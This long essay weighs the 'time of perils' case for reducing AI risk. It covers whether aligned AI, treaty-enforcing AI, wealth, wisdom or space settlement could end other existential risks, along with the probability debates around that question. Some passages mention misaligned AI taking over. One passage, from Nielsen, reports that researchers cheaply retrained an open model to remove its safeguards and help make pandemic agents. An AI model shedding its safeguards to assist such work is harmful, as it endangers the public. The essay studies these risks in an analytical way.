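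One way to prevent misuse is to build AI that does what it ought to do and refuses harmful orders, whoever gives them. But if its idea of what it ought to do is slightly wrong, people may be unable to change it, and error correction would preserve the mistake. People can change an obedient AI while they control it, but so can anyone who takes control from them.

A compromise would be an AI that obeys a broad coalition and acts on important matters only with wide consent. A terrorist group could not easily take over such a coalition. Rethink Priorities expects that people might broadly agree on preventing existential threats even if they disagreed about settling space or creating digital minds, so a coalition could provide safety without settling every other question. AI systems might also enforce the coalition's rules against its own members. But everything in *AGI and Lock-In* that would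 keep a good coalition in power would also keep a bad one in power, so the quality of the regime depends on who is in control when it becomes permanent.

The remedies also conflict. A defender strong enough to stop every later rival would be too strong for anyone to stop if it drifted or the wrong people took it over. Several strong AIs that kept each other in check could survive the failure of one, but having more systems in more hands would give people more chances to build or misuse a dangerous one. To keep the 100*v* of version A, the combined risk from later misaligned AI, drift and misuse must stay well below 0.01 percent per century.

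AI risk could plausibly fall that low if the transition ended with a dominant system or coalition that had good aims from the start and could verify its successors. It is much harder to see how the risk would fall that far if people merely got through the first superhuman systems without a catastrophe. Ord's 10 percent estimate leaves a 90 percent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years, but that 90 percent includes both outcomes, and the argument from AI alone depends on the first.

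## What could end the other risks

If there are serious risks besides AI, aligned AI (version B) or something else (version D) has to end them. Either way, those risks have to fall about 740-fold, from 7.4 percent this century on Ord's estimates to the 0.01 percent per century that gives version B its value of 93*v*.

That 0.01 percent has to cover all sources of risk combined. Ord puts the natural risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like at 0.01 percent per century, so the total would reach that limit even if every human-made danger disappeared. The risks from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen dangers, which Ord puts at 3.3 percent each, would both have to fall about a thousandfold, to a few thousandths of a percent. Nuclear war, at 0.1 percent, would need a smaller cut.

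### Shulman's seven developments

Carl Shulman expects the seven developments listed in the EA Forum entry to bring existential risk close to zero within a few centuries. They address different dangers, and only some of them need advanced AI.

| Development | Danger it addresses | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and better technology | Natural disasters | No |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation | Pandemics | No |
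| Technology that protects neutral countries | Nuclear winter | No |
| Local production | Lasting collapse after a disaster | No |
| Space settlement | Disasters confined to one place | No, but AI might bring it closer |
| Aligned AI | Misaligned AI "and many other things" | Yes |
| Stable policies, such as treaties enforced by AI police | War and weapons of mass destruction | Largely |

A rich society can watch for asteroids and store enough food to survive several failed harvests. Natural risk is already so low that a modest improvement would be enough, but some of the protection is itself dangerous. Full safety from asteroids would require being able to deflect large ones. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord and others advise against developing this technology, because its military and mining uses are more likely to send asteroids towards Earth than away from it.

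Defences against pandemics would remove much more of the total. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and a network to identify and track new pathogens. Lamps and masks can stop even a pathogen nobody has seen before.

Suppose that in each century a hundred groups release a pathogen that would kill everyone if nothing stopped it. Keeping the risk of extinction to 0.01 percent per century would require defences that fail only about once in a million attempts. Three layers that each stop 99 percent of attacks would achieve this if they failed independently. But a group that knew about the layers would look for a pathogen that could get past all three, so the failures would probably not be independent.

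Shulman's third development, technology that makes neutral countries immune to nuclear winter, might include ways of producing food without sunlight. The danger may grow along with this protection, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, even in a full-scale war. But if AI and robots made the world's industry many times larger, countries could build arsenals many times larger.

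Local production would help survivors rebuild after a disaster, because a town that could make its own medicines and machine parts would not depend on factories on another continent. It would not prevent any disaster, however, and equipment that can make almost anything can also make weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss machines that would assemble products atom by atom and could print medicines and computer chips, but also drones and new kinds of organism.

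Whether AI risk itself ends depends mostly on whether aligned AI can block misaligned AI. The "many other things" in Shulman's sixth item correspond to premise 7, and his seventh item suggests how AI might deal with them. Almost every country would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but no country can be sure that the others are keeping their promises. Rivals could jointly build and inspect AI systems that checked laboratories and arsenals and stopped any violation. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such systems "treaty bots", and add that two states might verifiably program their automated armies to obey an agreement.

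Treaties already exist without AI, but an AI enforcer could watch far more places than human inspectors and apply the same rule indefinitely. It could also cover many different dangers, because it would act on the people who might use a weapon, whatever the weapon was. Most of the developments on Shulman's list that don't need AI cover fewer dangers, so version B relies heavily on AI enforcement.

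### Aligned AI and dangerous discoveries

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks alignment would not remove the main danger. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic problem with artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give its users, whether or not it ever got out of control. The same understanding of nature leads to both cures and weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine, materials and computers, and also to nuclear weapons.

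A superintelligence that sped up science might find what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one today. One of his candidates is a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people without symptoms. Another is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria. They could also overwhelm the biosphere, and germicidal lamps and masks would do little to protect crops and wild species.

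An aligned AI would refuse to help a cult make such things. Nielsen gives several reasons why this would not be enough:

- Armies, some open-source developers and people who value knowledge for its own sake will want systems that don't refuse.
- Removing safeguards is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents.
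- "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people will always disagree about what an AI should refuse to do, so it is easier to build an unrestricted system than an aligned one.

Some people would use these systems to do harm. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits. Some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Police found that the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people, yet its attacks killed only dozens. A superintelligent assistant could give such groups the competence they have lacked.

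Nielsen also thinks alignment work brings the danger closer. Training models on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. He thinks safety depends on both the system and the world in which people use it, and he compares this with fire. People have been learning to control fire for thousands of years, yet in 2014 the United States still spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost $55 billion to fire.

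Nielsen's argument applies to both version A and version B, because an aligned AI, or a copy of it without its safeguards, might create the risks that version A leaves out.

One reply is that AI would help defenders too. People could control the equipment that makes genetic material, screen orders for dangerous sequences and use AI in police work. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects it to work well in the short term. He also concedes that someone in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet law and better government kept pace reasonably well. He doubts they will again if discoveries come much faster, and nothing guarantees that defence will be as easy as attack.

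Another reply is that an AI acting as it ought to would avoid developing technologies that human institutions could not handle. People can sometimes foresee such dangers. Nielsen himself reports that scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a warning and publicly abandoned the work. But this reply works only if nobody with a less scrupulous AI makes the same discoveries.

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's, considers the case where a single superintelligence ends up controlling everything. Alignment would then matter more than anything else, since there would be no rival systems to misuse. Nielsen answers that safety would still require more than alignment, which companies have commercial reasons to work on anyway. But he allows for Byrnes's case, writing that other parties will build their own superintelligences unless one organisation "rises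 to totalitarian dominance".

Nielsen's argument therefore shows that premise 7 does not follow from alignment alone. Version B also needs control over who else can build or use a superintelligence. It already needed much of that control to end AI risk, and an AI that could stop every dangerous rival would also prevent the catastrophes that depend on unrestricted AI. The AI would still have to deal with people who misuse discoveries that are already public, and with weapons developed without AI.

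### Bostrom's vulnerable world and the price of surveillance

Nielsen's recipe for ruin is an extreme case of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have done more good than harm, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which there is too little preventive policing, too little global governance, and such a wide range of motives that some people will want to do terrible things.

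The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true without threatening humanity's existence. The forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* explains that devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people, but humanity might still recover completely. The time of perils argument concerns a stronger version, in which the technology would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to one reader's *Notes* on the paper, a vulnerable period ends when someone develops a protective technology that stops the dangerous one.

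If no such technology is possible, people have to stop anyone from using the black ball. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear that would send encrypted sound and video to a system looking for signs of forbidden activity. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an item on the ExI mailing list, reports that at $140 per tag the scheme would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

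The system's other drawbacks matter more than its financial cost. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, it would produce some 8,000 false alarms daily. The government that ran it could also use it against its opponents, and a permanent surveillance state could itself be an existential catastrophe. A one-time 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe during setup would reduce version B's value by only about 5 percent, but a 1 percent chance in every later century would remove almost all of that value.

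Critics doubt that such measures are necessary. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another forum essay, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue forever. Nielsen replies to the first point that many more people want power over others, and that competing for it could lead them to dangerous weapons. Even a few people would be enough to cause a catastrophe if the weapon were cheap.

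AI could make surveillance less intrusive. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems can forget information, so negotiating systems could examine both sides' secrets and then disclose only the agreement. An AI inspector could likewise report violations and delete everything else. People would still have to trust whoever decided what counted as a violation. According to *Charting the precipice*, how much monitoring the world would need depends on whether technology comes to favour attackers or defenders.

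### Dangers that nobody has thought of

Premise 11, that there are no unknown unknowns, is hardest to satisfy with defences built against a particular threat. Suppose people had eliminated AI risk and every other known danger in all later centuries, but Ord's estimated 3.3 percent risk from unforeseen dangers remained in each. Cutting AI risk by a tenth now would then be worth only about 0.3*v*.

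MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most of what is coming might be technologies nobody has imagined. They ask the reader to suppose that the century of intellectual progress after 1925 had happened in ten years. People in 1925 could have prepared in some ways, but even someone who tried hard to predict the main developments would have missed many of them.

Whether an AI could find such dangers in time depends largely on whether there is a limit to what people can invent. If there is, an AI with a long lead might explore every dangerous technology and prepare for them all. Otherwise, it would have to keep finding new dangers in time forever. Bernard raises both possibilities and notes that even limited progress could bring dangers nobody has conceived of.

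The search is itself risky because a full catalogue of dangerous technologies would be extremely valuable to a thief. But the AI might not need to know exactly how each weapon worked. If it controlled most factories and laboratories, it could check any unfamiliar device before letting anyone build it. Nobody has shown that this would work, but unlike a vaccine or an asteroid defence, it wouldn't require people to identify the danger in advance.

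### What cannot wait for later AI

Version B resembles an argument that MacAskill and Moorhouse reject. According to that argument, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other problem will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems. People should therefore, on this view, work on alignment now and leave everything else until later.

One flaw is that some problems will arrive before an AI that can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological progress so much that the annual risk of global catastrophe rises significantly for many years. They calculate, for example, that one large aircraft hangar could hold an insect-sized killer drone for every person on Earth. People could also use fairly advanced AI to seize a country before superintelligence existed, and the superintelligence would then probably belong to them.

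Other opportunities may close early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share power with the loser. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to agree. Laws on autonomous weapons and outer space may also set precedents that last for decades. Even if a helpful AI exists, governments may lack access to it, distrust it, or take only the advice they like.

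In the model that splits risk by source, both kinds of failure matter about equally. A 10 percent chance of extinction while people wait for a capable AI would lower the value of version B by about 10 percent. A 10 percent chance that a missed opportunity left a 1 percent risk in every later century would lower it by about the same amount, since a lasting risk of that size removes nearly all the value. Version B can still hold if these failures are possible but fairly unlikely.

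MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation can wait. They think nanotechnology, for instance, will probably come late, so preparing for it early has limited value. Their argument allows that aligned AI may end most of the other risks, but it shows that people must first get through a dangerous interval and make some good decisions without aligned AI's help.

### Growing wisdom

Version D relies on the time of perils ending in a way that doesn't need AI. *High risk, low reward* examines three such ways (wisdom, wealth and space settlement) and finds none convincing. Because Thorstad explicitly sets the AI argument aside, these objections don't count against version B.

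Ord hopes that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. He treats humanity as a collective agent that could grow in virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individual people stayed much the same. Bostrom is more cautious, saying that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

Thorstad objects that this would help too little, using unity as an example. A country with 5 percent of the world's people has reason to care about the deaths of those people. If it joined a united world that cared about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. Even if the other risks fell twentyfold as a result, from 7.4 to about 0.4 percent, cutting AI risk by a tenth would be worth only 2.5*v*.

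However, risk need not fall in proportion to people's concern about it. A united world would have no arms races between countries, and no single country could end those races alone, however much it cared. Thorstad's factor of twenty limits how much motivation could increase, but risk could fall by a larger or smaller factor. Still, nobody has explained how humanity would unite or how far risk would then fall.

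Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are, and danger may make voters less patient. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that the risk of human extinction makes people value the future less. Having children partly hedges against a person's own death, but not against everyone's. People in a dangerous world may therefore invest less in making it safe. The same effect would help once risk began to fall, because people would have more reason to plan for a future they expected to see.

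### Growing wealth

Aschenbrenner gives a more precise account, proposing that existential risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer. As people get richer, additional goods add less to their lives, while they have more to lose if they die, so a rich society should spend a growing share of its resources on safety. Economists have suggested that pollution follows the same pattern for similar reasons, and they call it an environmental Kuznets curve.

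In the model, some workers produce consumer goods and others produce safety. Consumption *C* and safety *H* depend on the technology in each sector and the number of people working there. The existential risk at any time is:

*δ_t* = *δ* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^−*β*

Here *δ* sets the overall scale, *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and *β* measures how strongly safety lowers it. Suppose *ε* is 1, *β* is 2, and both kinds of output grow by 2 percent a year. Risk then falls by about 2 percent a year and takes about 330 years to fall 740-fold. Most of the fall comes early, so if AI risk ended this century, cutting it by a tenth would be worth about 92*v*, almost as much as in version B.

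The result depends heavily on those exponents. If *ε* and *β* were both 1, equal growth in the two sectors would leave the risk unchanged. In that case, if technology were equally good in both sectors, a society that began with 1 percent of its workers in safety would have to raise that share to about 88 percent to get the same 740-fold fall in risk. If *ε* were larger than *β*, equal growth would raise the risk. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that if growth raises risk strongly and returns to research diminish rapidly, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

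Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments for the time of perils but objects that consumption isn't the main source of danger. AI and engineered pandemics come from new technology, which the model uses to produce safety as well as goods. More workers may not help until someone invents the right protection, and the invention may itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally. In practice, each country would rather let others pay for global safety. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the paper, reproduces a similar criticism by Shulman, who says the model treats policy as if all of humanity weighed consumption against danger and made a single decision.

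A later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), partly answers the point about technology. It argues that faster progress can lower total risk even if it raises risk in the short run, because humanity then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose there are five such levels, each carrying a risk of 3 percent per century. If each lasts a century, the total risk is about 14 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it is about 7 percent. This works only for state risks. Faster progress would not reduce a transition risk, and might increase it if people hurried.

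Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a newer version, which adds that new technology can also provide solutions to existing dangers. The abstract concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But in this version wealth lowers risk by making a "planner" more willing to pay for safety, so the objection about competing countries remains.

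MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite empirical work suggesting that as incomes rise, societies spend more on safety and become less likely to go to war. This is some direct evidence that wealth promotes safety, but it doesn't establish that risk would fall several hundredfold.

### Settling space

Sagan's case for settling many worlds depends on how independent their risks are. If four settlements each had a 7.4 percent risk of dying out per century, and those risks were completely independent, the chance of all four dying out in the same century would be only about 0.003 percent. The risk would stay that low if survivors always resettled the empty worlds. But if even a hundredth of each settlement's risk came from disasters that would strike every settlement, the total risk could not fall below about 0.07 percent per century. To reach 0.01 percent, shared disasters could make up no more than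 about 1/740 of each settlement's risk.

Thorstad accepts that space settlement would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but points out that these dangers are small to begin with. A misaligned AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could people carrying an engineered pathogen. Settlements in distant star systems would be safer, because a disaster might take years to spread between them, but Thorstad doesn't expect them for many millennia.

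Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that even if most settlements were vulnerable, some might not be. Some people would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off contact. A misaligned AI can travel as information only if someone receives it. Rendall thinks that with ten settlements in the Solar System, there is a reasonable chance that some would isolate themselves effectively, which would be enough to give humanity a long future.

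A commenter on Rendall's post answered that an AI could send killer probes instead of information, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. An AI that wanted all the resources it could get would have the same reason to attack a remote colony as to attack an isolated people on Earth. Rendall thought few attackers would have such motives and that distance would favour the defenders, who might see a probe coming. Another commenter pointed out that off-world settlements need very advanced technology to survive and may depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, which makes them harder to isolate.

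In version D, aligned AI has already removed the danger of AI takeover, which makes Rendall's case stronger. A pathogen needs a carrier, and a settlement could quarantine or refuse arrivals. The remaining worry is that more settlements would mean more places where someone could invent a weapon that destroys them all. A third commenter suggested self-replicating robots and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in physics that would spread through space and destroy everything in its path. Isolation would not protect against vacuum collapse, so if even one civilisation could cause it, spreading out might increase the total risk.

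AI might also make space settlement happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think spreading to other stars could become feasible soon after large industries develop in space. Probes could carry the information and machinery to start a new civilisation, with no living people on board. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think star systems would be comparatively easy to defend. On this account, space settlement depends heavily on AI, though people could in principle achieve it without AI.

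### Which mechanisms go far enough

Most of these mechanisms can't bring post-peril risk down to 0.01 percent per century, because each deals with only some of the dangers. Protection against natural disasters and nuclear winter lowers the total only slightly, and local production helps only if enough people survive to use it. Even perfect defences against engineered pandemics would leave about 4 of Ord's 7.4 percentage points. Greater wisdom could lower many risks at once, but nobody has made a good case that it would lower them several hundredfold. A few settlements that still depended on Earth would not reduce risk that much either.

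Rising wealth could reach the target within a few centuries if safety spending lowers risk much more strongly than growth raises it, and if countries cooperate well enough to fund that spending. Many independent settlements could also reach it if almost no disaster could strike them all. But if the other risks stayed at 7.4 percent for three thousand years before settlement ended them, cutting AI risk by a tenth would be worth only about 9*v*, which is still far more than the 0.125*v* in version C, where those risks never end.

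Of the mechanisms discussed here, only institutions that use aligned AI to enforce treaties and screen new technologies could plausibly bring total risk down to 0.01 percent within decades. They would have to prevent almost every attempt to build a world-ending weapon, recognise new dangers in time and remain under good control. An aligned AI that only gave good advice and refused dangerous requests would lower the other risks, but probably nowhere near enough for version B.

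## Judging the argument when its premises are uncertain

Nobody knows whether institutions that use aligned AI will bring post-peril risk down to 0.01 percent per century. To judge the argument anyway, a reader needs to estimate roughly how likely this is and how likely it has to be for the argument to work. Some writers multiply the probabilities of the premises and get a number close to zero, while others think a 1 percent chance is more than enough.

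### Multiplying the premises

Bernard illustrates the pessimistic approach in a footnote to *Charting the precipice*, assuming that the argument needs all 18 premises and that they are independent and equally likely. If each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.5¹⁸, or 0.00038 percent. At 75 percent each, it is 0.56 percent. Bernard thinks it reasonable to have a low credence (degree of belief) in the argument, and says that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable basing decisions on probabilities below 1 percent.

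Bernard also warns readers not to take these numbers seriously, partly because they depend on how many premises the argument is divided into. In the comments, he told Plant that four broad claims would be enough. Four claims at 50 percent each give 6.25 percent, more than 16,000 times the figure for 18 premises, although both versions describe the same future.

The premises also aren't independent. Bernard concedes that the calculation is open to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits a claim into many steps and gives each a middling probability without assuming that the earlier steps are true. For example, premise 7 is that aligned AI can solve the other risks, and premise 8 is that it eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. If each is given a 50 percent chance, multiplying them puts the chance of both at 25 percent. But an AI that could stop every war and pandemic could probably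 stop a misaligned rival too. If premise 8 is 90 percent likely given premise 7, the chance of both is 45 percent.

Bernard's premises 1 to 5 describe how misaligned AI would come to disempower humanity. Ord's 10 percent estimate of AI risk already allows for the chance that this never happens, and the value of cutting AI risk is proportional to that estimate, so multiplying by the probability of premises 1 to 5 as well would count the same doubt twice. Premises 7 to 11, which concern falling risk, need a separate probability. If each is 50 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3 percent. That chance is higher if they tend to be true together.

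The one-risk version drops premise 7 but needs the claim that no other risk is or ever will be serious. Dropping the premise therefore raises this figure only if that claim is more probable than premise 7.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI is the only serious risk there will ever be, and a 30 percent chance that aligned AI would end the other risks if there are any. The one-risk version then has a 5 percent chance of being right about the other risks, and relying on premise 7 instead gives considerably better odds. But the reader can count both possibilities, because the other risks cause no lasting trouble if they never exist or if aligned AI ends them. The combined chance is 5 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 95 percent, or 33.5 percent.

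The 5 percent is an example, but a much higher number is hard to defend. The claim covers every technology anyone will ever invent, and even for this century the broad sets of estimates include at least one serious risk besides AI.

### Why the lowest plausible rate matters most

Shulman denies that doubt about lasting safety makes the expected future short. In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, he cites a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman about discount rates, the rates at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. If several rates are possible, the average rate over a long period approaches the lowest plausible one.

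The same thing happens with existential risk. Suppose the risk after this century is equally likely to be 7.4 percent per century forever, as in version C, or 0.01 percent, as in version B.

| Centuries survived | Chance if risk is 7.4% | Chance if risk is 0.01% | Average of the two | Constant risk that would give this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 99.99% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 99% | 49.5% | 0.7% |
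| 1,000 | Almost none | 90% | 45% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 37% | 18% | 0.02% |

After a hundred centuries, the high rate adds practically nothing to the overall chance of survival, because humanity would almost certainly be extinct if that rate were the true one. The overall chance is therefore about half what it would be if the low rate were certain. According to Shulman, doubt reduces the expected length of the future by a constant factor and does not compound over time. Compared with certainty of lasting safety, a 50 percent chance halves that expected length, and a 10 percent chance divides it by ten. Shulman thinks the chance of reaching a robustly safe state is above 50 percent, and says that the post's argument for a short future needs more than 99 percent confidence that humanity will never reach one.

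A reply to Shulman raised a difficulty from economics. Weitzman averaged what a future dollar is worth today, but in 2004 Christian Gollier showed that averaging what a dollar today would be worth in the future gives the opposite result, in which the effective discount rate rises towards the highest possible rate. According to a survey quoted in the reply, most economists in the debate came to think that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why. The puzzle matters less for extinction, because there is only one way to calculate humanity's chance of survival, which is to average its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is.

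Another commenter explained that to apply this, one should estimate the size of the future at each possible rate of risk and then average those estimates. Averaging the rates first gives a very different answer. Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives an example. The Stern Review puts the annual chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years at 0.1 percent and about 10,000 at 0.01 percent. If both estimates are equally credible, the expected future is 5,500 years, whereas averaging the two rates would suggest only about 1,800.

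### What modest odds are worth

The earlier figures for versions B and C make it possible to put numbers on this. Cutting AI risk by a tenth is worth 93*v* if aligned AI ends the other risks and 0.125*v* if they continue. If the probability that it ends them is *p*, the expected value is:

*p* × 93*v* + (1 − *p*) × 0.125*v*

When *p* is 10 percent, the sum is about 9.4*v*. At 1 percent it is 1.05*v*, and at 0.1 percent about 0.2*v*. Averaging the risks first would give 0.14*v* at 10 percent, which is nearly 70 times too little. The two parts of the sum are equal when *p* is about one in 740. Below that, most of the value comes from the dozen or so centuries that humanity can expect anyway.

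These results depend on how low the risk would fall, so the table also covers the lower estimate of one in a million per century.

| Probability that aligned AI ends the other risks | Value if post-peril risk would be 0.01% | Value if it would be 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93*v* | 9,260*v* |
| 10% | 9.4*v* | 926*v* |
| 1% | 1.05*v* | 93*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.2*v* | 9.4*v* |
| 0.001% | 0.13*v* | 0.2*v* |

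Rendall thinks a reader could reasonably assign a 5 or 10 percent probability to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival. That would make the cut worth between 4.8*v* and 9.4*v* at the higher post-peril risk. A commenter asked why he chose 5 percent and not 0.5 or 50. Rendall answered that the figure was a subjective judgement, but was confident that 0.5 percent was too low. The question matters because the cut's value is almost proportional to this probability, which nobody has a method for measuring.

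All of this assumes that AI risk ends after the transition. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it does, and a 10 percent chance in that case that aligned AI also ends the other risks, the probability of lasting safety is 5 percent. The cut is then worth a little under 5*v*.

The probability used must also be the probability that risk will fall and never return. In reply to a commenter in 2022, Thorstad distinguished a future in which risk drops and stays low from one in which it occasionally rises again to about its present level. Suppose risk is 0.01 percent in 99 centuries out of a hundred and 7.4 percent in the other one. The cut in AI risk would then be worth about 11*v*, compared with 93*v* if risk never rose again. A reader who is 10 percent confident that risk will be low in most of the coming centuries therefore can't use the 9.4*v* in the table.

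Uncertainty can also weaken the objection that unforeseen dangers would undermine version A. If those dangers were certain to pose a permanent risk of 0.1 percent per century, they would cut version A's value from 100*v* to about 9*v*. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of a permanent 1 percent risk per century and a 90 percent chance of no such risk. The average risk is the same at the start, but version A keeps about nine-tenths of its value because the danger probably doesn't exist. The objection is therefore strongest for a reader who is sure that unforeseen dangers will persist.

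### Survival as evidence

Sittler points out that long survival would be evidence of low risk. For example, a reader might give a 10 percent chance to a lasting risk of 0.01 percent per century and a 90 percent chance to a lasting risk of 7.4 percent per century. Humanity has about a 2 percent chance of surviving fifty centuries at the higher rate and is almost certain to survive them at the lower one. Anyone alive after those fifty centuries who started with the same probabilities should be about 84 percent confident in the lower rate. Their estimate of the risk in the next century would have fallen from 6.7 percent to about 1.2 percent, even though the risk itself had not changed.

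This is a good reason not to apply today's average risk to every later century, but it doesn't justify people today being more than 10 percent confident in the lower rate, because they haven't yet survived those fifty centuries. The mixture calculation already fully accounts for the effect, so raising *p* because survivors would be more confident would count it twice.

A comment by Toby Crisford on Chappell (2025), *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, shows how hard it is to judge which beliefs about the far future are overconfident. Crisford imagined one person who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10 percent chance and another who gives it one in 10²⁰. The second person seems wildly overconfident, but can give a sensible-sounding estimate, one in a thousand, of the chance that humanity dies out in the fiftieth century if it survives until then. The first person apparently has to give a vanishingly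 small figure for the same chance.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that the first person could also say one in a thousand, and then suppose that the risk halves every century after that. Crisford pointed out that this gives a risk of about one in 10¹⁸ by the hundredth century, which again looks overconfident. Crisford then worked through the mathematics and withdrew the objection. The expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk falls only in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries survived, and nobody would find it strange to put the risk at one in a million after surviving a million centuries.

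Crisford may have given up too soon, because the sum grows extremely slowly. If the risk in the *N*th century is 1/(*N* + 1), humanity has only about a 1 percent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. If we count only the next billion years, its expected future is about 16 centuries. If the risk were 1/(2*N*) instead, it would be about 3,600 centuries. So the value depends heavily on the risk at each date, and the total is infinite only if we count futures far longer than stars will shine. Learning from survival makes a long future more credible, but we still need a reason to expect that risk will be low.

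### Whether a 1 percent chance is enough

Thorstad writes that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" and that pessimism may therefore count against the importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell objects that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a reader gives 99 percent credence to models in which little is at stake and 1 percent to a model in which the stakes are extremely high. The high-stakes model then determines the expected value, unless an equally large opposite outcome cancels it. To show that the stakes are low, a critic therefore has to show that the high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely.

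Chappell is right that a claim can be probably false and still matter a great deal. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But a 1 percent credence isn't always enough to support the astronomical value thesis. If the post-peril risk is 0.01 percent, that credence makes a one-tenth cut in AI risk worth about one century like the present, which is a great good but not an astronomical one. The credence supports the thesis only if the future that the cut might secure is far larger than we'd expect at that level of risk.

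In a December 2025 reply to Thorstad, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog measures the larger future by the number of people who could live in it. One estimate of the number of happy people who could ever live is 10⁵². If that estimate has a 0.01 percent chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸, and lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Reducing this a hundredfold to allow for Thorstad's criticisms hardly changes the conclusion.

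Thorstad answers both writers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Reflective Altruism, the blog where Thorstad criticises effective altruism. Thorstad has argued that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has produced enough evidence for it. The post calls the two writers' approach the "nontrivial probability gambit". Thorstad describes this as leaving both objections unanswered, giving the hypothesis a modest probability, and relying on the future being so large that a modest probability is enough.

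Thorstad objects that anyone can argue this way for any conclusion. Pascal's Wager recommends belief in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Critics reply that one could equally imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would give it a probability below one in 10¹⁰⁰. There are countless stories of this kind, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad thinks we should give any story about the far future a tiny probability unless evidence supports a larger one.

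The strong form of the time of perils hypothesis claims that existential risk is 10 to 20 percent this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination of these claims should be given a probability of 1 percent, or even one in 10¹⁵.

Chappell complained that the blog post misrepresents *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, which explains how expected value works and doesn't argue for a particular probability. Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonably plausible and thinks neither side may assume its starting point is correct until the other refutes it. Thorstad replied that philosophers already know how uncertainty works, and that academic papers should leave readers to decide how improbable a poorly supported claim is.

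Another commenter, David Mathers, was unsure whether Thorstad's very low probability was wrong but thought the carols were a poor comparison. He argued that risk could be high and then low in many ways, whereas the carol story is very specific. He added that longtermists had given arguments that risk is high now. Above all, he said, few people will ever want compulsory carols, but people generally don't want humanity to die. That may remain true for millions of years, which gives them a lasting motive to make the world safe.

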